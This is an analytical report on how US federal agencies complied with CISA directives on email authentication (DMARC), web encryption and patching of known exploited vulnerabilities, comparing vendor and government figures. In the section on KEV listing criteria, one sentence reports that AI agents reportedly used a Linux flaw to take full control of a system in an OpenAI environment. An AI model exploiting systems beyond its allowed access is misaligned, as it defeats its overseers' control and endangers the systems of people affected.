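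Agari's list grew from 1,106 domains in January to 1,144 in July, which is too small a change to matter much. According to its October post, 42 percent of the domains were at "reject" in July, but according to its July post, 551 of the 1,144 still had to get there, which means 52 percent were already at "reject". The higher figure is probably right.

In Agari's breakdown by agency, the five agencies with the most domains (Health and Human Services, the General Services Administration, Treasury, Justice and Interior) had 414 of their 460 domains, or 90 percent, at "reject". The Executive Office of the President, which includes the White House, had 9 of 25. Agencies with only one or two domains made up most of the 46 that had finished and most of the 57 that had no record or were still at "none".

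Agencies moved quickly partly because they had outside help. Proofpoint's *Federal DMARC Adoption Rates Increase Significantly to Address BOD 18-01 Deadline* (2018) reported that the share of agencies using an outside DMARC provider rose from 7 to 21 percent between January and October. It also reported that many agencies had not planned or budgeted for the work when the directive came out.

### Three counts at the deadline

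Agari, Proofpoint and Valimail published widely different figures for federal compliance around the final deadline. Valimail's figure appeared in *Half of Federal Agencies On Track With DHS Email Requirement* (2018).

| Company | Date | Domains checked | With any DMARC record | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 15 October | 1,144 | 85% | 74% |
| Proofpoint | 11 October | 1,311 | 74% | 60.5% |
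| Valimail | 9 October | 1,315 | 75% | 50% |

Much of the disagreement arose because the companies used domain lists of different lengths. Agari found 977 domains with a DMARC record, Proofpoint about 970 and Valimail 981, but Agari got a higher percentage because its list was about 170 domains shorter. The longer lists probably contained more domains that nobody was maintaining. Agari noted that agencies had retired some of the domains it counted as having no policy during the year.

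Agari and Proofpoint agreed less on how many domains had a DMARC policy of "reject". Agari found 851, and Proofpoint about 810. Proofpoint's count was four days older (eWeek, 2018), which could explain the gap. Proofpoint also counted only domains with SPF in place, which lowered its figure from 62 percent to 60.5 percent.

Timing also explains part of Valimail's low figure. By 15 October its count had risen to 57 percent, according to Axios' *Many government agencies miss email security deadline* (2018). That is about 95 more domains in six days. Valimail's count was still some 100 domains below Agari's on the same date, so the two companies may have applied different tests to the same domains. In its published research, for example, Valimail has generally not counted a domain as protected if it exempts its subdomains. DHS had the same rule, so if this explains the gap, Valimail's count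 was closer to what the order required.

To reconcile the two counts, Axios took the most favorable number from one and the least favorable from the other, and concluded that at least 851 domains complied and at least 564 did not. Those add up to 1,415, which is 100 more than Valimail's whole list. Axios could be right only if Agari tracked at least 100 compliant domains that Valimail missed, which seems unlikely because their record counts were so close.

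Agari's list also included domains that the order did not cover. The Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence community's shared site together had 65 domains, and none was set to "reject". Without them, Agari's figure would be 79 percent.

All three companies sell DMARC services and could benefit from either low or high figures. High figures are good publicity, and Agari, which called this the fastest adoption of DMARC by any sector in history, had been supplying DHS with research on it. Anyone can look up the records, so the companies' discretion lay mostly in which domains they included and what they counted as compliant.

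An agency could also comply with the order without setting its domains to "reject". Agari's founder, Patrick Peterson, told eWeek that an agency could comply by giving DHS a plan to adopt DMARC. The share of domains at "reject" therefore measures protection and may understate legal compliance.

### How much came from domains that send no mail

Many of the domains that met the full requirement were easier to bring into compliance because they were not set up to send mail. Agari put their share at 66 percent in July 2018, and Valimail put it at 63 percent in October. Agencies register such domains to redirect visitors, run a website or keep others from using the name.

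Agencies had secured an estimated 95 percent of the domains that sent no mail and about 55 percent of those that did, based on combined data from Agari and Valimail. In October, Agari counted 278 domains that had no record or were still at "none", of which 28 sent no mail and 250 did. It found 851 domains at "reject". If Valimail's 63 percent also holds for those, about 536 of them sent no mail and about 315 did. Using Agari's 66 percent from July instead lowers the estimate for domains that sent mail only to about 54 percent.

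The headline figure of 74 percent therefore overstates how well agencies did at the hard part, setting mail-sending domains to "reject." Fewer than 10 percent of all domains were at "reject" when DHS issued the order. Even if all of those sent mail, they would have made up only about a fifth of mail-sending domains. That share rose to more than half in a year, which is a large change for work that involves tracking down contractors.

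Domains that send no mail were easy to secure, and doing so was worthwhile because a forger can use their names just as well as any others. CISA's *Enhance Email & Web Security*, a guide for states and private organizations, lists among the lessons from the directive that many organizations did not understand why such domains needed DMARC.

### Did the order cause the change?

DMARC had been publicly available since 2012, but only about 18 percent of federal domains used it by October 2017. The share nearly doubled within a few weeks of the order. The timing makes it likely that the order caused the increase, but adoption might have been rising quickly everywhere for another reason, such as growing worry about phishing. Comparing federal domains with domains the order did not bind is one way to check.

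The exempt agencies in Agari's table are the closest comparison for the civilian agencies. Of the 65 defense and intelligence domains, 61 had no DMARC record in October 2018 and the other 4 were set to "none". Valimail similarly found that 92 percent of military domains had no record. The exempt agencies work for the same government and attract at least as much interest from forgers. The comparison is imperfect because they differ from civilian agencies in other ways, and some may have had their own plans for email security.

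Large companies made little progress on DMARC. In 2017, International Business Times reported that 39 of 500 large companies, or about 8 percent, were using it, though it is unclear at what setting. In 2018, Valimail said that 93 percent of Fortune 500 companies could not stop others from spoofing their domains. Over about the same period, the share of federal domains set to "reject" rose from 4 percent to 50 percent, according to Valimail.

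A later comparison by Valimail found that 73 percent of federal domains had a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject", compared with 21 percent for the Fortune 500, 19 percent for global technology companies and 11 percent for US healthcare. Slavin reproduces these figures in *DMARC Adoption Benchmarks Across Industries* and argues that federal agencies adopted DMARC because they were required to, since even the companies that build email systems were far behind. Slavin works for a company that sells SPF software, but MediaPost, a marketing trade publication, reported the same study and gave the same explanation.

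State and local governments, which had no general order to follow, have adopted DMARC more slowly than federal agencies did. Valimail's *2026 State of DMARC Report* (2026) covers every level of US government, from federal agencies to town offices and courts. About half of the domains were at "quarantine" or "reject", up about 6 points during 2025. By Agari's count, the share of federal domains at "reject" rose more than 60 points in the year of the order. If anything, this comparison understates the difference, because state and local governments had a new reason to adopt DMARC by 2025. Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025.

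There is therefore strong evidence that the order caused most of the change in email. "The order" here includes everything DHS did to support it, such as weekly scorecards, training and webinars, and the data don't separate the effect of the legal command from the effect of that support.

The directive's effect on websites is much harder to isolate. OMB had already required HTTPS and HSTS on all public federal sites in 2015, and DHS said in the directive that federal sites were already ahead of the private sector. The .gov registry had begun preloading new federal domains automatically in 2017. BOD 18-01 banned old protocols and ciphers and set a new deadline for the existing HTTPS and HSTS requirements, but most of the progress on HTTPS may have come from the earlier policy.

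### The cipher that agencies could not turn off

BOD 18-01 required agencies to disable 3DES on their mail servers by 13 February 2018. More than 50 could not, because their email vendors did not let customers turn it off. GAO took this number from a CISA report to OMB. Vendors had a plausible reason for caution, because STARTTLS doesn't force encryption. If a vendor refused 3DES, an old mail server that supported nothing better might send its mail unencrypted.

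DHS learned of the problem from agencies and then started talking to the vendors. In September 2018, seven months after the deadline, it issued a temporary exception. Assistant Secretary Manfra's *Temporary Policy Exception for BOD 18-01* required each agency to name the vendor responsible, estimate when 3DES would be gone and describe what it would do in the meantime. Once a vendor made the change possible, DHS would notify that vendor's customers, who would have 30 days to comply. The ban on 3DES on web servers stayed in force.

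One vendor began to retire the cipher in February 2019, with no firm end date, and by June another had released a tool that let agencies disable it. CISA's guide said Microsoft would begin to disable it in July 2019, 17 months after the original deadline. The guide also advises anyone writing similar rules to collect feedback before releasing them, to avoid vendor problems. Officials at the General Services Administration said they never got that kind of consultation.

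The episode may help explain why so few agencies complied fully even though they had met each requirement on at least 83 percent of their domains. GAO counted only three fully compliant agencies in March 2018 and six in both October 2018 and May 2019. If the scans counted 3DES against agencies that had an exception, dozens of agencies could not have reached full compliance. Of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample, the vendor problem affected seven in April 2019, and three met every requirement in May. Those figures fit this explanation, but they would also fit if the scans had excused agencies with an exception.

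### Since the deadline

Agencies kept coming into compliance after the deadline. Valimail's *80% of federal agencies now use DMARC*, from 2019, put compliance at 80 percent, up from 57 percent at the deadline and 4 percent when its count began. About 30 percent of the total rise came after the deadline, and the domains that remained by then were presumably harder to bring into compliance.

Later compliance is less clear. Slavin cites a 2020 Valimail figure of 75 percent of all federal domains at "quarantine" or "reject", slightly below the 2019 number. *Understanding CISA BOD 25-01 DMARC Requirements for Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace*, from dmarcian, another company that sells DMARC services, reports on a survey of 713 US government email domains, conducted in September 2025 according to Slavin. Of these, 62 percent were at "reject", 5 percent were at "quarantine" and 14 percent had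 no record. PowerDMARC's *United States DMARC & MTA-STS Adoption Report 2026* (2026) put government domains at 80.1 percent, compared with 49 percent for all the US domains it covered.

These samples differ too much to show a trend. PowerDMARC checked only hundreds of domains across all industries, so its government sample must be small, and dmarcian's may include domains that no directive covers. The samples suggest that roughly 60 to 80 percent of government domains are at "reject" eight years after the order. According to CISA's guide, adoption tends to level off at 90 to 95 percent because agencies' systems keep changing. That is higher than any of the companies' figures, perhaps because CISA could leave out dead or exempt domains.

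About one in ten of the 713 domains in the dmarcian survey probably had a faulty or missing SPF record. Slavin reports that 60 percent had SPF errors, which would undermine DMARC across much of the government, but that figure seems to describe only the domains with problems. dmarcian's breakdown of errors covers 108 such domains, and SPF faults account for 64 percent of them.

The directive remains in force. In August 2025, CISA listed it without the "revoked" label it puts on withdrawn directives. BOD 25-01, the cloud security directive of December 2024, repeated the "reject" requirement for agencies that use Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace for email.

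A newer standard, MTA-STS, closes the gap in STARTTLS by letting a domain's owner require encryption of mail in transit instead of merely offering it. DHS did not include MTA-STS in BOD 18-01, and only 3.4 percent of the government domains in PowerDMARC's report used it. GAO's analysis of the May 2019 scans still appears to be the most recent official government-wide measure of compliance with the web requirements.

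## Patching internet-facing systems under BOD 15-01 and BOD 19-02

Agencies have to keep patching because people keep finding flaws in software already in use, whereas they could finish the email work in BOD 18-01 except for new domains. DHS issued a standing order on patching, BOD 15-01, in May 2015, and CISA tightened the rules with BOD 19-02 in April 2019. Both orders covered only internet-facing systems, so DHS could check the results with its own scans.

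### The two sets of rules

| | BOD 15-01 (2015) | BOD 19-02 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Critical | Critical and high |
| Deadline | 30 days | 15 days for critical, 30 days for high |
| Clock starts | When DHS issues the weekly report listing the flaw | When a scan first detects the flaw |
| If the agency is late | Written justification with the obstacles, planned steps and a time frame | Remediation plan, due three working days after CISA sends the form |
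| Reports to OMB | Quarterly | Monthly |

BOD 15-01 gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws, starting when the weekly report came out, so the deadline could fall as late as 37 days after detection. BOD 19-02 shortened it to 15 days after detection.

CISA explained in its announcement of BOD 19-02 that attackers were taking less and less time to exploit a vulnerability after discovering it. *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems*, a CISA guide for states and companies, cites industry estimates that put the average at 15 days, the same as the new deadline. A scan usually detects a flaw some time after attackers could have learned of it, so an agency that used its full 15 days would often finish after the average attacker had started.

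The meaning of "critical" also changed. CISA's *Critical Vulnerability Mitigation Requirement*, the text of BOD 15-01, describes critical flaws as those with a severity score of 10 out of 10. Since June 2022, CISA has used the latest version of the scoring system, in which critical flaws start at 9. Figures from different years may therefore cover somewhat different sets of flaws.

BOD 19-02 remained in force for seven years, until CISA revoked it in June 2026 with BOD 26-04.

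### One flaw from detection to closure

CISA looks for flaws in agencies' public servers by scanning the internet addresses that agencies report to it. *Vulnerability Remediation Requirements for Internet-Accessible Systems*, the text of BOD 19-02 with its guidance, requires agencies to report new or reassigned addresses within five working days and forbids them to block the scans. The scans cover only fixed IPv4 addresses. If an address shows nothing open to the internet, CISA marks it "dark" and checks it again every 90 days, so a server that appears there could run for almost three months before CISA finds it and the period for fixing its flaws begins.

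CISA emails an agency within 24 hours of detecting a flaw in its systems. The agency's security team opens a ticket for whoever runs the server, who may work in another bureau or for a contractor. That person tests the patch, arranges a time to restart the server and installs it. CISA's guide notes that decentralized organizations have trouble coordinating this work, and advises network owners whose own staff do not run their networks to find out who does.

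An agency cannot ask CISA for a special scan to confirm a repair. CISA rescans each address automatically, at a frequency that depends on the most severe flaw there, and lists a flaw as mitigated once the scanner no longer detects it. The recorded closing time therefore includes the wait for the next scan and slightly overstates how long the repair took.

An agency that thinks the scanner made a mistake can send evidence, such as a screenshot showing the operating system. If CISA accepts it, the finding drops out of the main report for 365 days, after which the agency must submit its evidence again. CISA says that accepting the evidence does not confirm that the finding was false.

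If the flaw is still there after day 15, CISA sends the agency the remediation plan form. Returning the form does not excuse the missed deadline, and DHS still counts the flaw as late in its statistics. CISA also starts to escalate, following steps described in the January 2021 edition of *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity*, a DHS progress report. It reminds the agency's contact person a day or two after the deadline and again five business days later. After five more business days it goes to the chief information security officer, then ten business days later to the chief information officer, and ten after that to the senior official responsible for risk. The critical flaw is about two months old by then.

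### Patching times from 2015 to 2019

GAO published four years of results from DHS's scans. Each year runs from 21 May to 20 May, with times counted from first detection.

| Year | Critical flaws closed within 30 days | Median days to close | Mean days to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies closed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws within 30 days, or 69 percent. The simple average of the four yearly rates is 73 percent. The overall rate is lower, so the first and fourth years, when agencies did worst, must together have had more flaws than the two years between them, by a rough estimate 60 percent of the total.

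The 12 agencies that GAO examined in detail improved in much the same way. They closed about 61 percent of their critical flaws within 30 days in the first year and about 90 percent in the second. One agency cut its average time to close them from about 60 days to about 17. Four of the 12 had no critical flaws in the third year.

### Was the shutdown to blame for the fourth year?

The share of vulnerabilities closed within 30 days fell from 85 to 61 percent in the fourth year. DHS officials attributed the drop to the 35-day partial government shutdown that began in late December 2018, which furloughed many of the people who fix vulnerabilities.

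The shutdown was too short to account for the whole drop unless its effects lasted well beyond it. It overlapped the 30-day window of every flaw that scans first found between about 22 November and 25 January, a span of 65 days. If new flaws appeared at an even rate, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found in those 65 days but closed 85 percent of the others on time, the on-time rate for the year would be about 70 percent. For the rate to fall to 61 percent, agencies would have had to miss the deadline for every flaw found over more than 100 days.

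Even the 70 percent is too pessimistic, since some agencies stayed open and staff would have fixed many of the November flaws before the shutdown started. But flaws may not have appeared evenly, and staff who came back to five weeks of unfinished work may have been slow to fix flaws found in February.

DHS's quarterly figures also suggest that the shutdown was not the only cause of late patching. They use a stricter measure, the share of critical flaws fixed within 15 days and high ones within 30. According to the June 2019 edition of *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity*, agencies met those deadlines for 32 percent of flaws from October to December 2018 and 38 percent from January to March 2019. The October to December figure was lower even though only the last ten days of that quarter fell in the shutdown.

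DHS also attributed the low figures to BOD 15-01, which was still in force and did not require agencies to fix high-severity flaws at all or critical ones within 15 days. That helps explain why the figures were low, but not why they fell, since agencies had managed 52 percent under the same directive in fiscal year 2018, which ended in September. Unless DHS changed its measure between the two years, agencies had already slowed down before most of the shutdown took place. The shutdown probably slowed them further, but the published data don't show what else contributed to the decline.

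### The tail

In the second and third years, more than a few critical flaws stayed open for a month, although the median patching time of 6 days suggests that agencies had them under control.

The simplest model assumes that agencies close the same fraction of the remaining flaws every day, whatever their age. With a 6-day median, half the flaws are open after 6 days, a quarter after 12 and an eighth after 18. After 30 days, or five halvings, about 3 percent should remain, but 13 percent were still open in the second year and 15 percent in the third. Under the same model, the mean time to close a flaw is the median divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

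| Year | Open after 30 days, predicted | Open after 30 days, actual | Mean days, predicted | Mean days, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 27% | 42% | 23 | 53 |
| 2016–17 | 3% | 13% | 9 | 18 |
| 2017–18 | 3% | 15% | 9 | 13 |
| 2018–19 | 15% | 39% | 16 | 34 |

In every year, more flaws stayed open than the median implies, and the mean time to close them was also longer than it implies. Proportionally, the gap in the share still open was largest in the second and third years, when the median was shortest, and the gap in the mean was largest in the first year.

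GAO's median may exaggerate the gap, because DHS may have calculated it from closed flaws only. In the most extreme case, none of the late 15 percent in the third year had closed when DHS did the calculation, so the 6-day median would describe only the other 85 percent. Agencies would then have closed 42.5 percent of all flaws by day 6. At a constant rate, about 6 percent would remain open after 30 days, which is still less than half the actual 15 percent. More flaws therefore stayed open past 30 days than a constant rate would predict, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

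The most likely explanation is that agencies could patch most of the flaws in the normal course of work, but others had no patch. CISA's guide says that most of the vulnerabilities it had identified came from operating systems that their makers no longer supported, and that organizations often kept these systems because replacing many at once cost too much. A shorter deadline does little to speed up fixes that require replacing a machine.

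The averages also give a rough estimate of how long agencies took to fix the late flaws. If flaws closed on time took a week on average, the late ones must have taken about three months on average in the second year and about seven weeks in the third. These estimates leave out any flaws that never closed.

An agency can fix most critical flaws on time and still be unlikely to have a perfect record. If an agency has 20 critical flaws in a year and each has a 15 percent chance of still being open after 30 days, it will have three late ones on average, and its chance of closing all 20 on time is 0.85^20, or about 4 percent. Twenty is a high number, since 3,600 flaws across 99 agencies over four years comes to about nine per agency per year. With nine flaws, the chance of closing all of them on time is only 23 percent.

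These figures assume that each flaw is fixed or left open independently of the others, but flaws cluster, as mistakes on email domains do. If one obsolete server has six critical flaws, all six will probably stay open together. Clustering raises the chance of a perfect record above 4 percent and concentrates the late flaws in fewer agencies. If all of an agency's flaws always closed or stayed open together, that chance would be 85 percent, but the few agencies that failed would have every one of their critical flaws exposed. GAO's table has no breakdown by agency, so the true figure could be anywhere between 4 and 85 percent.

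### Results under BOD 19-02

Within two months of CISA issuing BOD 19-02, Matthew Hartman, then acting director of the division that ran the directives, told the trade magazine FedTech that the average time to fix "closed vulnerabilities" had fallen since March, when CISA began sharing the new rules with agencies. He said the average was now shorter than the new deadlines for both critical and high-severity flaws (*DHS Order Requires Agencies to More Quickly Patch Critical IT Vulnerabilities*, 2019).

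The average is weak evidence of compliance because, after only three months, agencies would not yet have closed most of the hardest flaws, so it left them out. Even an accurate average of less than 15 days could include many late repairs. In the third year of GAO's table, the mean was 13 days, yet 15 percent of critical flaws took longer than 30 days.

Hartman also said that CISA often reported "only a handful" of overdue critical flaws, compared with hundreds of unpatched ones in 2015. The number overdue at any one time can be that low even when agencies miss many deadlines. The third year probably had about 700 critical flaws, of which about 105 were patched late. If those were overdue by 17 days on average, as the seven-week estimate implies, only about five would have been overdue on a typical day. A daily count of overdue flaws is a good measure of current exposure, but it understates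 how often agencies are late.

DHS's progress reports are more informative because they give the share of all critical and high flaws that agencies fixed on time, meaning within 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high ones. The reports use fiscal years, which run from October to September.

| Period | Fixed on time | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2018 | 52% | 80% |
| Fiscal year 2019 | 59% | 70% |
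| Fiscal year 2020, first three quarters | 77% | 70% |
| Fiscal year 2020, full year | 75% | 70% |

The 2018 and 2019 figures come from the December 2019 edition of *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity*, where DHS says compliance rose substantially once BOD 19-02 was in place. Agencies fixed 35 to 38 percent of flaws on time in the first half of fiscal year 2019, depending on whether DHS's second-quarter figure was cumulative. To reach 59 percent for the year, they must have fixed about 80 percent on time in the second half, assuming similar numbers of flaws in each half.

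Agencies did not keep up that pace. The September 2020 edition of *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* reported that they fixed 77 percent of flaws on time in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2020. In the final quarter, they fixed 343 of 488 on time, or 70 percent. That met the target, which DHS had lowered from 80 percent in 2018 to 70 percent, but it left 145 serious flaws on internet-facing systems past their deadlines.

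The 75 percent for 2020 reflects a harder standard than the 85 and 87 percent in GAO's best years, because agencies had half as long to fix critical flaws and a new deadline for high-severity ones. The choice of standard can greatly change the result. GAO's third year and fiscal year 2018 overlapped by more than seven months, but the results were 85 percent on GAO's measure and 52 percent on DHS's.

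These figures exclude computers inside agencies' networks, which the two directives did not cover and CISA's outside scans don't reach. DHS, which wrote the patching rules, aimed to patch 90 percent of its own vulnerable workstations and similar devices within 30 days. It reported 79 percent for fiscal year 2019, with two months of data missing for one of its components. Its inspector general found that in fiscal year 2021 the department did not apply patches for critical and high-risk flaws on time on selected workstations and network equipment, and that its monthly scorecards contained inaccurate figures (DHS OIG, 2022).

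### The order or the scanning?

Agencies patched critical flaws much faster in 2017 than in 2015, and DHS told Congress that its clear expectations and deadlines were part of the reason. But DHS had also recently started scanning the agencies regularly and sending them lists of their flaws. That alone may have sped up patching, since an agency cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about.

Regular scanning and the BOD 15-01 patching deadline began too close together to separate their effects by date. OMB told DHS to begin regular scans in October 2014, and the directive followed seven months later. In its report to Congress on fiscal year 2014, OMB described the scans as a new process and said the next year's report would show their progress. According to GAO, agencies had no government-wide deadline for patching critical flaws before the directive. GAO's table starts on the day DHS issued the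 directive, so it has no baseline from before the scans or from the months of scanning without a deadline.

The first year is a poor substitute for a baseline because it included the backlog of old flaws that Hartman described. If DHS counted those flaws from the day scans first detected them, some would have been months old when the directive came out, which would inflate the first year's mean and lower its share closed within 30 days. Part of the improvement in the second year may come from clearing that backlog.

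High-severity flaws offer a better test of whether deadlines speed up patching. CISA's weekly reports covered flaws of every severity, but until April 2019 only critical ones had a deadline. In fiscal year 2018, agencies fixed 52 percent of critical and high-severity flaws combined within the standard of 15 days for critical flaws and 30 days for high-severity ones. In fiscal year 2020, when both kinds had deadlines, they fixed 75 percent in time. Neither year included the long shutdown. The increase suggests that scanning and reporting alone were not enough to make agencies patch quickly.

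The data don't show how much of the 23-point gain came from the deadline itself. In March 2019 CISA also began showing the number of high-severity flaws on the scorecards it sent to agency leaders, and in June it began sending alerts within a day of detection. The mix of critical and high flaws may also have changed between the two years. But the scorecards and alerts were part of how CISA enforced the order, so the data support the view that scanning plus a deadline works better than scanning alone.

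CISA may already have the data for a stronger test. It offers the same scans free to state and local governments and private companies, which get the reports but are not ordered to act on them. Comparing how fast these organizations and federal agencies fixed the same flaws would come closer to isolating the effect of the order.

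## Patching known exploited vulnerabilities under BOD 22-01

On 3 November 2021, CISA issued BOD 22-01, which required agencies to fix flaws that attackers had already used. CISA listed these flaws in a public catalog, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and set a deadline for fixing each one. The deadlines applied to office computers and internal servers as well as public ones. CISA said these were the first government-wide patching requirements to cover systems that don't face the internet. Under the earlier BOD 19-02, which stayed in force, agencies ranked flaws by severity and had deadlines only for internet-facing systems.

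### Why CISA stopped relying on severity

Agencies had far more flaws that looked urgent than they could fix. Researchers and vendors identified over 18,000 new vulnerabilities in 2020, and CISA noted that many of those rated high or critical were so complex that people had exploited them only in a lab.

Severity scores are only a weak guide to which flaws attackers use, as a rough calculation shows. Edwards (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, a study for the security ratings company Bitsight, found that nearly 60 percent of the listed flaws in its sample were critical, against 30 percent of the unlisted ones. Suppose attackers use 40 out of 1,000 flaws, in line with CISA's estimate of just under 4 percent. About 24 of those 40 would be critical, as would 288 of the other 960. If an agency patched all 312 critical flaws, about 8 percent of its patches would fix flaws that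 attackers use. That is twice the rate from picking at random, but it would still miss 16 of the 40. With a perfect list of exploited flaws, the agency could fix all 40 with only 40 patches.

### How a flaw gets onto the list

CISA lists a flaw if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear way to fix it.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it has a CVE number, and CISA then works with the vendor and the CVE program to get one assigned.

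Evidence of exploitation is harder to establish. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley, in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, a 2023 post by CISA officials, wrote that analysts can end up "chasing whispers of exploitation" online. Tips come from vendors, researchers, other governments, paid intelligence services and CISA's own work on break-ins. CISA trusts a vendor's advisory about its own product but checks other companies' claims and press reports against their original sources. If it still has doubts, it leaves the flaw off the catalog and makes an internal note. Neither scanning the internet for vulnerable machines nor publishing a demonstration counts as exploitation. Exploitation by AI can count. In August 2026, CISA listed a Linux flaw that AI agents had reportedly used to take full control of a system in an OpenAI environment, according to SC Media's *CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog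 Artifactory flaws* (2026).

The fix can be a patch or another protective step. If analysts can't find one, they press the vendor for it, which can take days. CISA's promise to update the catalog within 24 hours of getting evidence therefore presumably applies only once a flaw has a CVE number and a fix. CISA removes an entry only if the vendor's update causes worse problems than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has solved them.

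### The deadlines

BOD 22-01 gave agencies two weeks to fix flaws with CVE numbers from 2021 onward and six months to fix older ones, though CISA could shorten either deadline in cases of grave risk. The catalog started with 311 flaws in November 2021, according to HEAL Security, and The Stack (2021) counted 105 from that year that agencies had to fix within two weeks.

CISA gave each later entry its own due date. Edwards found that these fell into four groups: one week, two weeks, three weeks and six months. Three weeks became the usual period in early 2022. Flaws with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely as others to be used in ransomware attacks.

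CISA has not always described the rule consistently. Goldstein and colleagues wrote that the directive required agencies to fix listed flaws within 15 days on internet-facing systems and 25 days elsewhere. The directive doesn't make this distinction, and Edwards's four groups don't match it either. The 15 days may come from BOD 19-02. Any figure for flaws fixed "on time" therefore depends on whether the analyst used the catalog's due dates or a rule of thumb.

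### One entry, from listing to due date

Web Help Desk is a SolarWinds product for handling technical support requests. One of its flaws, CVE-2025-26399, had a severity score of 9.8 and could let an attacker run commands on the host machine. Microsoft and the security company Huntress reported that attackers, apparently the Warlock ransomware crew, were breaking into networks through flaws in the product.

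CISA listed a flaw in SolarWinds Web Help Desk on a Monday in March 2026 and told agencies to fix it by Thursday 12 March, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags SolarWinds, Ivanti, and Workspace One Vulnerabilities as Actively Exploited* (2026). Agencies had until 23 March to fix two other flaws listed the same day. If those two had the standard two-week deadline, CISA listed all three on 9 March and gave agencies three days to fix Web Help Desk.

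By the due date, an agency had to find out whether it ran the affected product anywhere, including on contractor-hosted servers, and then update it or take it off the network. Routine scanning was too slow to help much, because most agencies that waited for the next scan in BOD 23-01's 14-day cycle would have missed the deadline. An agency with a good software inventory could have looked the product up the same afternoon.

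### The published results

The government has published some figures on how fast organizations fix listed flaws. Goldstein and colleagues reported CISA's results for 2023, and Cybersecurity Dive covered a later CISA study of infrastructure operators. *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated Could Put the IRS Network* (2023), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the IRS.

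Private-sector figures come mainly from Bitsight and from Verizon's annual data breach report. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* (2026) covered Verizon's latest results. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) described data that the security company Qualys supplied for that report.

| Measured by | Whose systems | Clock | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2023 | Federal civilian agencies | 45 days of exposure | Share of listed flaws open that long fell 72% |
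| CISA, 2023 | State and local governments and infrastructure operators that had signed up for CISA's scans | 45 days of exposure | Share fell 31% |
| CISA, via Cybersecurity Dive | Infrastructure operators that had signed up for the scans | Not given | Average fixing time fell from 60 to 30 days in the two years to August 2024 |
| TIGTA | IRS, September to December 2022 | Days on the machine, against the catalog's time frame | 494 to 5,976 listed flaws past due |
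| Edwards | 1.4 million organizations worldwide, internet-facing systems, 2023 | First detection by Bitsight, or CISA's due date | Median of 174 days to fix, 40% fixed by the due date |
| Verizon, via CyberScoop | Over 13,000 organizations, 2025 | Detection | 26% fully fixed, median of 43 days |
| Abbasi | Organizations in the Qualys data, 2025 | Listing in the catalog | 35% still open after 28 days |

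### CISA's own figures

Goldstein and colleagues reported that federal agencies had fixed more than 12 million "findings" since November 2021, over 7 million of them in 2023. A finding is presumably one flaw on one machine, so a single browser flaw on 10,000 laptops would count as 10,000 findings. Routine updates would have fixed many of these without a directive. CISA didn't say how many findings remained open, so we can't calculate a compliance rate from the total. Better counting may explain part of the increase in 2023, because agencies were still moving to automated reporting that year, and each one that joined could add findings that CISA had not seen before.

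The 72 percent fall in the share of listed flaws open for 45 days or more is closer to a measure of speed, but CISA gave neither the starting share nor the date it counted from. A 72 percent fall could be from 50 percent to 14, which would still leave a sizable share open that long, or from 10 percent to about 3, which would mean agencies had nearly eliminated such long delays.

The Record quoted the same figures from Goldstein, who also said that federal agencies' exposure through listed flaws on internet-accessible systems fell 79 percent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even as the catalog grew. CISA could check that number independently with its outside scans.

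CISA also found that organizations fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. The larger gap is a little surprising, since BOD 19-02 already set deadlines for many unlisted flaws on those systems. But that directive covered only critical and high-severity flaws, and a few medium-severity ones that agencies left open for a year could have greatly raised the unlisted average.

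### Inside the IRS

TIGTA's audit of the IRS found that between September and December 2022, the agency had from 494 to 5,976 listed vulnerabilities past due, some of which had been in the catalog since its first day. On 15 December, the IRS database showed 91,559 machines with at least one listed vulnerability, but TIGTA could not determine how promptly the IRS had dealt with them.

Security companies often revise the signature that a scanner uses to recognize a flaw, for instance when the flaw needs a further patch. A machine that the IRS had already fixed could then show up as vulnerable again, with the original due date long past. IRS staff estimated that this happened with 75 percent of vulnerabilities, so some of the flaws listed as overdue were probably not late. Staff also updated the database by hand and had missed 14 catalog entries, which left other overdue flaws out of the count.

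When the IRS couldn't fix machines in time, it often filed a plan or formally accepted the risk instead of isolating them. CISA told the auditors that this was not compliant. Managers didn't want to disconnect machines that taxpayers needed to file returns. They also kept some less important machines online because those needed a connection to receive updates.

But when the Treasury Department asked the IRS to take machines off the network, the IRS isolated 974 of 1,001 within four business days. IRS managers said the Treasury had made such a request only twice. So an agency can remove the exposure within days, at least for machines that nobody urgently needs, even when the permanent fix takes months.

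IRS managers also complained that CISA listed some flaws for which the vendor had no patch. CISA answered that every entry comes with instructions for fixing the problem. Both may be right, because CISA accepts mitigations other than patches. Managers also said that the vendor's fix was sometimes a new version of the whole product, which takes far longer to test than a patch.

### Federal agencies against everyone else

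Bitsight scans networks from the outside without asking permission, so it can compare federal agencies with organizations that the directive doesn't bind. In 2023 it could detect 195 of the listed flaws, about a fifth of the catalog. Edwards found that agencies fixed 63 percent more of these flaws by CISA's due date than other organizations did.

That is a relative difference. The absolute gap averaged about 15 percentage points, and both figures are consistent with other organizations fixing roughly 24 percent of the flaws on time and agencies roughly 39 percent. Agencies did better on urgent flaws, fixing 53.6 percent of critical ones with a one-week deadline on time, compared with 34.2 percent at other organizations.

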